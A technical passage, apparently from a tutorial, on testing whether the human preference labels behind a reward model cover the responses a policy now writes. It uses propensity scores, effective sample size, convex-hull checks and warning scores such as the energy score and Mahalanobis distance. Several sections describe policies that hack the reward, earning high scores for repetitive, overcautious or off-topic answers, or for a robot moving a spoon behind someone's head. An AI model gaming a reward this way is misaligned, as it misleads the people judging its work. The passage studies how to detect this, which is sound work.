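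This condition should include the prompt's features, even though anything a prompt adds equally to both responses' scores cancels out. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in creative writing. Suppose the reward is −(c − best)²/8, where c is conciseness from 0 to 10 and best is 8 for a summary and 4 for a story. A response with c = 8 then beats one with c = 4 in 88% of comparisons for a summary but only 12% for a story, so labels collected only on summaries would favor the wrong response for a story.

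Covering every combination is still hard, because two yes-or-no features of the prompt and ten of each response give 4 × 1,024 × 1,024, or about 4.2 million, combinations. The developer can reduce this by assuming that each response feature adds a fixed amount to the reward for a given kind of prompt. That leaves only 40 weights to determine, ten for each of the four kinds of prompt, and the comparisons only have to cover differences in the ten features within each kind. But if two features interact, for instance because detail helps only when it is correct, a developer who relies on this assumption can miss a gap in coverage.

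### Leaving out too much or keeping too much

Suppose judges compared many answers with citations, and every citation was real. The policy has since begun to invent some. The developer draws 1,000 labelled answers and 1,000 target answers. All of them have citations, but 300 of the target answers cite sources that don't exist. If the only feature is whether an answer has citations, every propensity score is 0.5, so the scores don't reveal the difference between the samples. If the feature is whether the citations exist, answers with real citations score 1,000/1,700, or 0.59, and those with invented ones score 0.

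*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes feature collapse, in which a neural network can map unfamiliar inputs to the same region of its feature space as familiar ones, so measuring distance or density there fails to reveal the unfamiliar ones. One cause is that training does little to preserve differences between inputs that don't help with the network's task. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates feature collapse to neural collapse, in which a classifier's features for all inputs of the same class become nearly identical.

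A network can have good test accuracy even if its features have collapsed. In a toy example with two classes, *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares equally accurate networks, one of which has collapsed features. Training a network to reconstruct its input as well as classify it doesn't always prevent collapse. In the image experiments of *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023), some features that didn't help distinguish the classes still disappeared completely.

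A more effective remedy in those experiments was to limit how far the network can shrink or stretch distances. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) writes this bi-Lipschitz condition as

L₁ · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x₁, x₂),

where d is the distance between two inputs, h gives their features, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, while the upper limit stops trivial changes from having large effects. It is harder to choose a suitable d for text than for images. Adding the word "not" changes very little of a text but can reverse its meaning, whereas a paraphrase can change every word and leave the meaning intact.

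Features that retain irrelevant detail cause the opposite error. If the old policy begins 99% of its responses with "Certainly" and the new policy begins 1% that way, this word alone gives every response a propensity score of 0.99 or 0.01. The populations then hardly seem to overlap, even if judges don't care how a response begins.

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, measured a similar effect in simulated documents where certain words defined the treatment. When the features included those words, an average of 99.98% of documents had propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. Deleting the words before computing the features reduced this to 1.7%. It also reduced the bias of a propensity-weighted estimate of a true effect of 0.5 from 0.090 to 0.009.

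They also tried erasing every linear trace of the treatment from the features. This removed nearly all the extreme scores, but the bias was 0.110, the same as with no adjustment, because the erased information included the confounders. By analogy, a developer can delete "Certainly" before comparing the two policies but shouldn't delete everything that distinguishes them. If the new policy also writes longer answers and judges care about length, the developer has to keep length in the comparison.

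Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, express the trade-off as a bound. They estimate the effect of one attribute of a text while adjusting for features of the rest, and the bias from omitted features satisfies

|bias| ≤ σ · ν · C_Y · C_D.

Here σ² is the mean squared error in predicting the outcome from the features, and ν² is the mean squared weight that the estimate places on a text. The analyst chooses C_Y and C_D to represent how much the omitted features could improve predictions of the outcome and the weights, respectively. Extra features tend to reduce σ but increase ν. When estimating an average effect, a text with propensity score e has an expected squared weight of 1/e + 1/(1 − e), which is 4 at e = 0.5 and 51 at e = 0.02. If extra features moved every score from 0.5 to 0.02 and C_Y and C_D stayed the same, σ would have to fall by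 72% to leave the bound unchanged.

### Which features a developer may drop

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes two justifications from causal inference for dropping a feature. One relies on a balancing score, which is a summary b(X) of the features X. Once b(X) is known, the rest of X gives no further information about which population a case came from. The propensity score is the coarsest balancing score. If strict overlap holds for b(X), it also holds for X.

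For example, a developer might log 100,000 pairs from the current policy and choose pairs for labelling at random within each combination of topic and length. If the target population is the rest of the log, topic and length form a balancing score, and the developer can ignore every other feature when checking overlap. This relies on knowing how the pairs were selected, and once reinforcement learning changes the policy, its new responses may differ in ways that the selection rule doesn't describe.

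The other justification relies on a prognostic score, a summary r(X) that contains all the information in X about the potential outcomes. The developer can then drop a feature that completely separates the populations, such as "Certainly", if it has no effect on preferences. D'Amour and colleagues note that overlap in a prognostic score is often a weaker requirement than overlap in all the features. Latent sufficiency is essentially the assumption that the chosen features form a prognostic score.

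Better overlap alone does not justify dropping a feature. In *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap*, Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) measure poor overlap by the average squared ratio of one population's density to the other's. For reward models, this is the target density divided by the labelled density, squared and averaged over labelled cases. It equals 1 if the populations match and is infinite if the target contains a kind of case that the labelled population lacks. They prove that summarising the features can never increase this measure. In the citation example, dropping the feature that records whether the sources exist lowers it from infinity to 1, but the developer knows no more about invented citations than before.

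Clivio and colleagues also show that, for normally distributed features, prognostic scores have the best overlap within a certain family of summaries that leave the estimate unbiased. In their simulations, the accuracy of estimates based on prognostic scores depended heavily on the outcome model. In the hardest setting, with 500 cases and 1,000 features, regression on an estimated prognostic score reduced the root mean squared error from 1.26, the error with all the features, to 0.89. When the outcome model was unsuited to the data, the error was 4.86 with the prognostic score and 1.62 with an estimated balancing score.

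A reward model is an estimated prognostic score, so this justification is circular if the developer uses the model to decide which features matter. If every labelled citation was real, the labels contain no evidence about invented ones, and the model may give no weight to whether a citation is real. Dropping that feature for this reason would hide the gap. Clivio and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming at least weak overlap in the original features before summarising them. Gui and Veitch also summarise a text by its predicted outcomes, one as if it were polite and one as if it were rude, but they have observed outcomes for both polite and rude emails. A developer has no labels from the unjudged part of the target population.

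The evidence for dropping a feature therefore has to come from outside knowledge or from comparisons that vary it. To test "Certainly", the developer could ask judges to compare 400 pairs of responses that differ only in that word. If the judges prefer the version with the word in 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for that preference rate is about 45% to 55%, so the word is worth at most about 0.2 points of reward on those kinds of prompt.

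### Comparing the candidate features

A general text embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text, is easy to compute and doesn't depend on the preference labels. But it can miss what decides a preference, such as an error in a proof, while retaining stylistic habits that separate the populations. Lin and colleagues compared several embeddings with simpler features on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, using a clinical trial as the benchmark. Overlap was much worse with the MPNet embedding than with BERT, although both have the same number of dimensions. Compressing MPNet to 200 dimensions improved overlap with little loss in predicting the outcome.

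The reward model's final hidden layer helps to show which labelled texts the model treats as similar, because two responses with the same final hidden state must receive the same score. It doesn't show whether those texts are similar in the ways that matter to people. The score is a single linear function of this layer, so training on preferences does little to preserve any other information there. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *DARM* that reward models even learn to neglect the prompt when they train on data in which response quality depends only weakly on it. An answer that fits one prompt but not another could then look equally well covered by the labelled data under both prompts.

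Human-readable attributes, such as topic, correctness and tone, make it easier to see what a gap consists of and which comparisons would fill it. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, seven attributes that GPT-3.5 extracted from each post gave one of the two estimates most robust to omitted information. However, every method's 95% interval included both zero and the trial's result, so we can't tell from this experiment which features were most accurate. The main weakness of attributes is that a developer has to think of them. If the new policy invents sources, a list that was complete for the old policy may have no attribute for that.

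If the old policy wrote the labelled responses and the new one writes the target responses, a response's exact propensity score is p_old/(p_old + p_new), where p_old and p_new are the probabilities the two policies give it for the same prompt. But small differences in token probabilities multiply over a long text. If the new policy gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher, p_new/p_old is 1.05^200, or about 17,000, and the propensity score is about 0.00006, even if nothing a judge would notice has changed. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens avoids this, but a fluent true answer and a fluent false one can then have the same value.

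In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) take the internal state of the language model that writes or repeats a text, and train a second network to reduce it to a small summary of the features that affect the outcome. In simulations with political candidates' biographies, their method had smaller errors than methods based on existing embeddings. It assumes separability, meaning that the feature under study can change while the other relevant features stay the same, and it needs outcome data to learn the summary.

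Since no candidate avoids both errors, a developer can run the same check with a list of attributes and with a compressed embedding, then read the cases that only one of them flags. If only the embedding flags a group of responses, the developer looks for what sets them apart. If it is something such as an invented source, the developer adds it to the list of attributes. If it is something such as a habitual opening word, the developer can remove it from the text before the next check, once judges have shown that they don't care about it. If only the attributes flag a group, the embedding probably doesn't represent that attribute well enough to detect the gap.

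## Running overlap diagnostics on preference data

After choosing the two populations and the features, a developer can check overlap with a classifier. The developer draws a sample from each population, mixes the samples, and trains the classifier to predict which sample each case came from. The estimated probability that a case came from the labelled sample is that case's propensity score.

Suppose judges have labelled 50,000 responses and the developer samples another 50,000 from the policy's current output. Both samples contain everyday advice, legal documents and agent transcripts, which are records of a language model using software tools to carry out a task. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example treats each response as one case and uses the kind of response as the only feature. With real preference data, each case would be a prompt and its two responses, but the steps would be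 the same.

### Training and calibrating the classifier

Any classifier that outputs probabilities will work. *Three routes to one answer* (Karim, 2026), a tutorial on estimating treatment effects, combines logistic regression, penalised logistic regression, and a random forest.

A flexible classifier can memorise its training cases and score them near 0 or 1 even if the two populations are identical. The developer should therefore split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every case has a score from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. Responses to the same prompt should stay in the same part, because otherwise the classifier can learn to recognise the prompt.

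The developer then calibrates the scores on held-out data. If 20% of the held-out cases that score about 0.10 are labelled, a score of 0.10 should become 0.20. Calibration matters most for low scores, where small errors have large effects. With samples of equal size, lowering a score from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the estimated ratio of target to labelled cases from 99 to 199.

Low scores are also the hardest to calibrate. A held-out fifth of the example would contain about 1,000 agent transcripts from the target sample and 10 from the labelled one. The ratio is 100, but with only 10 labelled cases, its 95% interval runs from about 54 to 208.

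### From scores to an effective sample size

Next, the developer plots the scores of the labelled and target cases as two distributions on the same axis. In the example, a tenth of the target cases form a separate peak at 0.01, where there are almost no labelled cases.

Bayes' rule converts each score e(x) into a density ratio, which is how common a kind of case is in the target population relative to the labelled one:

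w(x) = p_target(x) / p_labelled(x) = (1 − e(x))/e(x) × n_labelled/n_target.

The last factor corrects for unequal sample sizes. If the developer had sampled only 10,000 target responses, the propensity score of legal documents would rise from 0.33 to 0.71, but the last factor would be 5, which would keep their ratio at 2.

| Kind of response | Labelled | Target | Propensity | Weight | Share of squared weights |
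|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 44,950 (89.9%) | 35,000 (70%) | 0.56 | 0.78 | 5% |
| Legal documents | 5,000 (10%) | 10,000 (20%) | 0.33 | 2 | 4% |
| Agent transcripts | 50 (0.1%) | 5,000 (10%) | 0.01 | 100 | 91% |

The density ratio is also the weight that a labelled case needs in an estimate of an average over the target population. Each labelled agent transcript has to represent 100 target ones, so an unusual label on one of them has a large effect on the estimate. The effective sample size measures the resulting loss of precision. *Anticorruption Enforcement and Sale Mechanism Choice in China's Land Market* (2026) defines it as the size of an unweighted sample that would give the same precision as the weighted one. The usual formula is

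(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the example, the weights sum to 50,000 and their squares sum to about 547,000, so the effective sample size is about 4,570, or 9% of the labelled responses, compared with a low of 95% in the land-market study. The 50 agent transcripts account for nearly all the loss. Without them, the remaining 49,950 responses would have an effective sample size of about 42,900 for the rest of the target population.

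If the developer used labels with an effective sample size of 4,570 to estimate how often judges agree with the reward model across all target cases, the 95% margin of error would be at most about 1.5 percentage points. For agent transcripts alone, it could be 14 points. The developer should therefore compute the effective sample size for each important kind of case as well as for the total.

The last step is to sort the target cases by propensity score and read the lowest ones. In the example, the 5,000 lowest are all agent transcripts, so reading 20 of them would be enough to identify the gap. A random sample of 20 target cases would contain only about two agent transcripts. Real cases don't fall into such neat categories, so the developer has to work out what the lowest-scoring ones have in common.

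The 50 labelled transcripts show that judges could receive such cases, so this is a practical violation of overlap. If judges labelled another 950, the effective sample size would rise to about 34,600.

### Why only the target cases need cover

To estimate a drug's average effect on all patients, a study needs patients of every kind both with and without the drug. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, explain that estimating the effect only on patients who took the drug requires only that similar patients went without it, and vice versa. Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, similarly explain that data used to evaluate a new treatment policy only have to cover the treatments that the policy would give.

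Reward models likewise need every kind of target case to occur in the labelled population, but the labelled population can also include kinds of cases that the target population lacks. Suppose judges had also labelled 20,000 poems and the policy never writes poetry. Those poems would have a propensity score of 1 and a weight of 0. The developer would learn nothing directly about the target population from them, but including them wouldn't leave any of that population uncovered.

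This changes how to apply advice written for treatment effects. Karim recommends always reporting the score distribution of each group, the share of cases outside a window chosen in advance (his is 0.025 to 0.975), and what the analyst did with those cases. For a reward model, only the lower limit matters, and the useful figure is the share of target cases below it. In the example, 10% of target cases fall below the limit, compared with 5% of all cases and 0.1% of labelled cases.

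Karim also raises any score below the window to the window's lower limit, which caps the weights. In the example, this would reduce the weight of agent transcripts from 100 to 39 and increase the effective sample size to about 17,900. But agent transcripts would then count for 4% of the estimate instead of 10%, so the apparent improvement would come from giving less weight to the cases with the least coverage.

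Karim argues for checking overlap before choosing an estimation method. In his two main datasets, estimates varied much more across methods when overlap was poor. In a study of 1,566 smokers, the scores of those who quit and those who didn't overlapped well, between 0.044 and 0.759, and estimates of the weight gained by quitting ranged only from 3.32 to 3.39 kg across six methods. In a study of job training, the scores of participants and the comparison group barely overlapped, and estimates of the effect on annual earnings from the same six methods ranged from −$833 to −$5,644.

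### Reassuring figures and false alarms

Summary figures such as the overlapping coefficient, the area that the two score distributions share, can look good even when part of the target population has almost no coverage. *Toward a practical handbook for choosing among causal inference methods* (2026) simulated five levels of this coefficient, from about 20% to 80%. Almost all the methods performed poorly when overlap was low, and all of them worked properly when it was high. The three-group example has a coefficient of 80%, even though it lacks labelled agent transcripts. The best possible classifier would identify a response's source only 60% of the time, which could also be mistaken for evidence that the populations are nearly the same.

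Overlap can also be poor even when most scores fall in the range shared by both groups. In *Early Assessment Submission and Subsequent Course Outcome* (2026), 97% of the 1,820 students had scores in that range, but the effective sample size was only about 510 because a few students in the smaller group had very large weights, up to 38.6.

The effective sample size can miss gaps in the labelled data because it depends only on the labelled cases. If the 50 labelled agent transcripts were deleted, it would rise from 4,570 to about 42,900, even though a tenth of the target population would no longer have any labelled counterpart. The average weight over the labelled cases, which should be 1, would fall to 0.9. An average well below 1 therefore suggests that some target cases have no labelled counterpart.

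A plot of the scores can also hide a complete lack of overlap. Karim calls such a plot reassuring but not conclusive, because it can't show that every region of the feature space contains both groups. Suppose half of the labelled responses are short legal documents and half are long pieces of everyday advice, while the target responses are long legal documents and short pieces of everyday advice, also in equal numbers. In both populations, half of the responses are short and half are legal. A logistic regression that considers length and topic separately gives every response a score of 0.5, although no kind of response appears in both populations. A calibration check would miss this error, because half of the responses that score 0.5 are labelled. A classifier that considers combinations of features, such as a random forest, would separate the two populations.

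Karim warns that an overfitted classifier, or chance gaps in a small sample, can make overlap look poor when the populations do overlap. Checking calibration on held-out cases can help identify this problem. If half of the cases that score 0.01 turn out to be labelled, the extreme scores come from the classifier, not the populations. The developer can also randomly split the labelled sample in two and run the whole procedure on the halves. Every true score is then 0.5, so the spread of the estimates shows how much variation the procedure itself creates.

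### Checks that need no classifier

King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, object to using estimated propensity scores to check for overlap at all. The standard test of such scores is whether labelled and target cases with the same score have similar features. But where the populations don't overlap, this test fails even if the scores are correct. An analyst who sees it fail can't tell whether the propensity model is wrong or the populations don't overlap. To test the model, the analyst would first have to remove the cases outside the overlap, which are the cases the model was meant to identify.

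They instead measure directly how far a case is from the data, and prove that this distance limits how much the choice of model can matter. Suppose two models give the same prediction at the centre of the data, and their predictions change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance. At a distance d from the centre, the predictions can then differ by at most (L₁ + L₂)d. If both rates are 1 point of reward, two such reward models could differ by up to 2 points at a distance of 1 and 10 points at a distance of 5.

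The simplest of their tests uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data. A target case is inside the labelled hull if some weighted average of labelled cases reproduces its features, using weights that are never negative and that sum to 1. Suppose three labelled answers have these features:

- 100 words and no citations
- 500 words and no citations
- 500 words and four citations

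An answer with 300 words and one citation is inside the hull, because averaging labelled answers with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 reproduces it. An answer with 200 words and three citations is outside. Its length and citation count are each within the labelled range, but judges saw no answer that short with that many citations. The hull test also flags the long legal document in the length and topic example, because no average of short legal documents and long advice produces one.

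Computing the whole hull is impractical with more than about eight or nine features. King and Zeng avoid this by using linear programming to check only whether suitable weights exist, which takes seconds even with many features.

They applied the test to a widely studied question in political science: what would happen if autocracies became full democracies, or the reverse? Of 5,814 cases, each one country in one year, only 28.4% were inside the hull after the change. Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was outside the hull, while Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside because the data included autocracies that resembled it in other ways.

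For a reward model, the developer needs to test only whether target cases are inside the convex hull of the labelled data. *WhatIf* (Stoll, King and Zeng, 2006), a guide to software for these checks, gives an example with two overlapping squares, each with data only at its corners. If one square is the labelled data and the other is the target, one of the four target points is inside the labelled square and three are outside. Three labelled points are also outside the target square, but the developer doesn't need to test for this.

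The hull test does not measure how many labelled cases there are. In the three-group example, a single labelled agent transcript would bring all the others inside the hull. A hull can also contain large empty areas. If every labelled answer has either 100 or 2,000 words, an answer with 1,000 words is inside the hull but far from any labelled answer.

King and Zeng therefore add a distance measure based on work by John Gower:

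G² = (1/K) × Σ |x_k − x′_k| / range_k,

where K is the number of features and range_k is the difference between the largest and smallest values of feature k. For example, two answers differ by 400 words where the range is 2,000, by 1 point on a 10-point scale of formality, and in whether they use tools. The terms are 0.2, 0.1 and 1, so G² is about 0.43.

As a rule of thumb, King and Zeng count a data point as nearby if G² is less than the geometric variability, which is roughly the average distance between all pairs of data points. They report that about 25% of the data was near the counterfactual of Hungary as a full democracy in 1989, and almost none was near that of Saudi Arabia as a full democracy in 1996. Stoll and colleagues' main example is the effect of United Nations peacekeeping missions after 122 conflicts. None of the 122 counterfactuals was inside the hull, and on average 1.3%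 of the data, or between one and two conflicts, was nearby. In the three-group example, 89.9% of the labelled responses are near a piece of everyday advice, 10% are near a legal document and 0.1% are near an agent transcript, so this check reveals the weak coverage that the hull test misses.

Similarly, in a nearest-neighbour check, the developer measures the distance from each target case to its k-th nearest labelled case and flags the cases where this distance is unusually large. The threshold can be, for instance, the 99th percentile of the distances from each labelled case to its k-th nearest labelled neighbour. The choice of k determines how many labelled cases count as enough. With k = 10, the agent transcripts in the example would pass because there are 50 labelled ones, but with k = 100 they would fail.

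These checks don't require a model of how the populations differ, but they do require sensible features and a sensible scale for each. Gower's measure weights every feature equally, so a difference in formality counts as much as a difference in correctness. The checks also become less useful as features are added, because almost every new case then falls outside the hull. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a reply to critics, King and Zeng (2009) accept that their measures may be too conservative if the critics' extra assumptions hold, but note that those assumptions can't be tested with observational data.

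### Turning the gap into a short rule

A developer with a list of low-scoring cases still has to work out what they have in common. One way to automate this is to look for simple limits on the features. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) does this for 1,507 patients with severe sepsis, whom doctors had sent either to intensive care or to an ordinary ward. Many intensive-care patients were sicker than any ward patient, so the data couldn't be used to estimate how they would have done on the ward. The method, later called MaxBox, searches for the largest box, defined by such limits, that contains only patients with adequate overlap.

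Oberst and colleagues' method, OverRule, allows more than one box and adds a check for whether there are any data at all. It has three steps:

1. Learn where there are data. The algorithm generates random combinations of feature values as a background. It then looks for short rules that keep nearly all the real cases, say 98%, and as little of the background as possible.
2. Estimate propensity scores within that region, and mark each case as adequate or not. A common threshold is 0.1.
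3. Find short rules that reproduce those marks. A penalty on the number of rules and conditions keeps the description short.

In the three-group example, the result could be "covered unless it is an agent transcript". If judges had seen only short legal documents, it might be "covered if it is everyday advice or a legal document under 2,000 words".

The first step is necessary because a classifier can return a moderate propensity score where neither population has any data. Suppose labelled answers average 200 words and target answers average 400, all in English. A classifier that relies on length might give a 300-word answer a score of 0.5 even if the answer is in Finnish, because nothing in its training showed that language matters. This can't affect the target cases in the sample, since their presence means that the target population has data there. The problem can arise later, when the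 policy changes and the developer applies the old classifier to new kinds of response.

Oberst and colleagues use measurements of iris flowers to demonstrate the problem. They looked for overlap between two species and left a third species out of the data. MaxBox's overlap region included several flowers of the missing species.

The accuracy test used data from a job-training trial combined with a comparison group from outside it. Only people in the trial could have received the training, so trial membership served as the ground truth for whether a person was in the overlap region. All three methods in the table below used the same logistic regression.

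| Method | People outside the overlap wrongly included | People in the overlap wrongly excluded | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity score alone | 10% | 9% | 96% |
| OverRule | 15% | 9% | 88% |
| MaxBox | 4% | 35% | 80% |

Oberst and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy inside and outside the overlap, and OverRule beats MaxBox on it. But for a reward model, wrongly including a case is usually the worse mistake, because it leads the developer to trust a score that no human judgments support. MaxBox wrongly included people much less often, but it also excluded a third of those who were in the overlap.

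The second test was to find surgical patients who could plausibly have received either a high or a low dose of opioids. OverRule's rules covered 27% of patients and matched the underlying random forest with 90% balanced accuracy. MaxBox's rules covered 17% of patients and matched it with 77% balanced accuracy.

Two surgeons and a medical student then discussed the rules, which they found easy to interpret and mostly in line with their predictions. One rule surprised them because it divided heart patients by whether they had also had urinary surgery. It did so partly because hospitals bill catheters as urinary procedures. One surgeon saw this as an advantage of readable rules, since a black-box score would have hidden the pattern. The participants struggled with a version that described the patients outside the overlap, because it contained too many double negatives. The study had only three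 participants, so it shows that experts can use such rules but not how often they would misread them.

Oberst and colleagues also tested the first step by deleting a group from the data and checking whether the rules showed it as missing. In artificial data with 22 yes-or-no features, they removed every case that had two particular common features. With suitable settings, the algorithm found the gap every time. They then removed all men with an irregular heartbeat from 5,000 real patient records, about 5% of the records. With the settings they recommend, the final rules included this gap in only 62% of runs.

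Some rules also described gaps of little interest. In one run on the patient records, 17 of the 23 rules excluded no patients, and Oberst and colleagues judged that most of these were combinations of rare features, such as two uncommon drugs, that never occurred together. Such a rule matters only if the policy produces that combination, so the developer should count how many target cases each rule excludes and start with the rule that excludes the most.

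## Warning scores for reward models and what they catch

The overlap checks described so far need a sample of the labelled data, which organisations that publish reward models don't always release. Even a developer who has the data may want each response checked as the model scores it. Researchers have proposed several warning scores that use the reward model's outputs or internal state. Some respond only to doubt, meaning that the model can't predict which response people would prefer. Others can respond to missing support, but only under certain conditions.

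| Score | What triggers a warning | Does missing support trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference margin | The two responses have similar rewards | Only by coincidence |
| Energy score | Both responses have low rewards | Only if the unfamiliar text happens to score low |
| Mahalanobis distance | The response's internal features are unusual compared with a reference sample | Only if the sample represents the labelled data and the features register the difference |
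| Ensemble disagreement | Models trained on the same labels give different rewards | Only if the models fill the gap in different ways |
| Laplace uncertainty | The labels carry little information about some of the response's features | Yes, if the gap is a direction of the last layer that the comparisons never vary |
| Sparse-autoencoder instability | The internal features resemble those seen when rewording reversed a preference | No |

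### The preference margin and the energy score

The preference margin is the size of the gap between two rewards, r(x,y) − r(x,y′). A larger margin means more confidence in the preferred response. A small margin suggests doubt, but it doesn't show whether people disagree about the case or the training judgments don't cover it.

A large reward margin doesn't show that the human judgments used in training support the model's preference, because optimisation favours responses whose rewards are mistakenly high. In the robot-feeding experiment by Tien and colleagues, for example, the policy that moved the spoon behind the person's head won by a wide margin on the learned reward.

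In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues found the same weakness in a classifier that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. They set a threshold on its uncertainty that 95% of familiar examples passed, so random guessing would also pass 95% of unfamiliar ones. The threshold passed more than 92% of the examples from one unfamiliar dataset and more than 95% from another.

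The energy score uses the level of the rewards as well as the gap. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, adapted it from image classification:

S = −log(e^r(x,y) + e^r(x,y′)).

A higher S is meant to indicate less familiar text. A classifier's output for a class rises as an input more closely resembles that class's training examples, so low outputs for every class suggest an unfamiliar input. This reasoning doesn't apply well to reward models, because Bradley–Terry training pushes the chosen response's reward up and the rejected one's down equally. A low reward may therefore only mean that a response resembles ones that judges rejected.

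The energy score S depends on the overall level of the rewards, which the comparisons also don't determine. If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, S is −2.3. Adding 5 to both rewards changes S to −7.3 but leaves the predicted preference unchanged.

The energy score can even rate familiar responses as less familiar than new ones. Two poor responses with rewards of −3 and −4 have a score of 2.7, which suggests unfamiliar text, although judges may have rejected thousands like them. If the policy finds a trick that raises one response's reward to 8 while the other stays at 2, the score is −8.0, which suggests very familiar text. The energy score is therefore least likely to flag the responses that optimisation favours.

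### An early test on translated text

LeVine and colleagues tested the energy score on a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They started with a dataset of English summaries that people had compared, which resembled the model's training data. They then machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The table gives averages over the three languages.

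| Text | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC of the energy score | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – | – |
| Translated prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Translated responses | 65.7% | 20.0% | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Both translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77.1% | 60.2% |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, measured over groups of predictions with similar confidence. For example, if the model is 80% confident in each of 100 predictions and gets 65 right, the gap is 15 percentage points. Translating the responses reduced both accuracy and calibration more than translating the prompts did.

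In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words, raising the probability of a change in steps. When they changed a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When they changed many, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. A confidence threshold would therefore work worst on mildly shifted responses, which are also harder for a reader to notice. The translated text behaved roughly like text with a 15% chance of a change at each word. LeVine and colleagues point out that the original human label may no longer hold for the most heavily altered text.

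Translated text doesn't necessarily lack support. If a translation preserves everything people care about in a summary, the English labels are also evidence about the translation, and the reward model loses accuracy because it fails to use that evidence. The detection results therefore show how well the energy score detects a change of language, which may differ from how well it detects missing support.

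### What a user would see

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen shifted case gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The energy score's AUROC of 72.8% means it ranks about three in four such pairs correctly.

FPR@95 is the false positive rate at a threshold with a 95% true positive rate, but researchers differ on which cases count as positive, and LeVine and colleagues don't define the term. Under the usual convention, which Li and colleagues state, familiar cases are the positives. FPR@95 is then the share of shifted cases that pass when the threshold is set to pass 95% of familiar cases. On translated responses, the energy score would miss 71.5% of shifted cases under this convention. Under the reverse convention, it would catch 95% of shifted cases but give false alarms on 71.5% of familiar ones.

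Suppose that 5% of 10,000 cases are unsupported, and that the energy score detects them as well as it detects translated responses.

| | Usual convention | Reverse convention |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported cases flagged | 143 of 500 | 475 of 500 |
| Supported cases flagged | 475 of 9,500 | about 6,790 of 9,500 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 23% | 6.5% |
| Unsupported share of the cases that pass | 3.8% | 0.9% |

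Under the usual convention, which is the more likely reading, more than three in four warnings are false. Cases that pass without a warning are only slightly safer than average, since 3.8% of them are unsupported, compared with 5% of all cases.

A weak score can still help a developer choose what to label. The 618 flagged cases contain 143 unsupported ones, whereas 618 cases chosen at random would contain about 31. *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* describes a method that uses an energy-based score to find responses the reward model may have misjudged, collects new feedback on them, and updates both the reward model and the policy. The method improved the reward model's results on RewardBench, a benchmark of reward-model accuracy. However, it won't collect labels for any kind of response that the score never flags.

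### Distance from familiar responses

A developer with access to the model's internal state can measure how unusual a response looks there. If h is the vector of a response's features in a hidden layer, and a reference sample has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the Mahalanobis distance is

D = √((h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance, D, measures each difference from the mean relative to the usual variation in that direction. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10, another has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. A response that is 5 units from the mean on both is half a standard deviation away on the first and five standard deviations away on the second, so D is about 5.0.

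Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply this distance to a reward model they call InfoRM. It compresses each text into a summary of 128 or 256 numbers before computing the reward. Training adds a penalty for the information that the summary retains, so the model keeps mainly what helps to predict people's preferences. To detect reward hacking, meaning responses that earn high rewards without being good, they:

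1. Take responses from the policy before reinforcement learning, and compute the mean and covariance of their summaries.
2. Compute the squared distance D² of each response from the policy during reinforcement learning.
3. Flag a response if a normally distributed summary would have a D² that large less than 1% of the time. With 128 numbers, the average D² is 128 and the threshold is about 168.
4. Report the share of responses flagged, which they call the Mahalanobis outlier probability.

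Miao and colleagues tested this on four language models and 15 datasets. They asked GPT-4 to label a response as hacked if it was repetitive, overcautious or off-topic. The hacked responses consistently had much larger distances than the others. When the policy trained against a standard reward model, the outlier probability stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Using this probability to decide when to stop training produced better policies than a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4. Miao and colleagues plot the distances but don't report an AUROC, so we can't compare their detection rate with the energy score's.

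Those results concern visible faults in the responses, and a response can lack support without having any of them. The reference sample also comes from the starting policy, not from the labelled data. Miao and colleagues justify this by assuming that the labelled responses and the starting policy's responses come from the same distribution. But in their main experiments, they fine-tuned the starting policies on ShareGPT conversations and trained the reward models on the existing HH-RLHF comparisons. The distance therefore measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, which may differ from how far it is from the text that people judged. A developer who has the labelled responses could compute μ and Σ from those instead.

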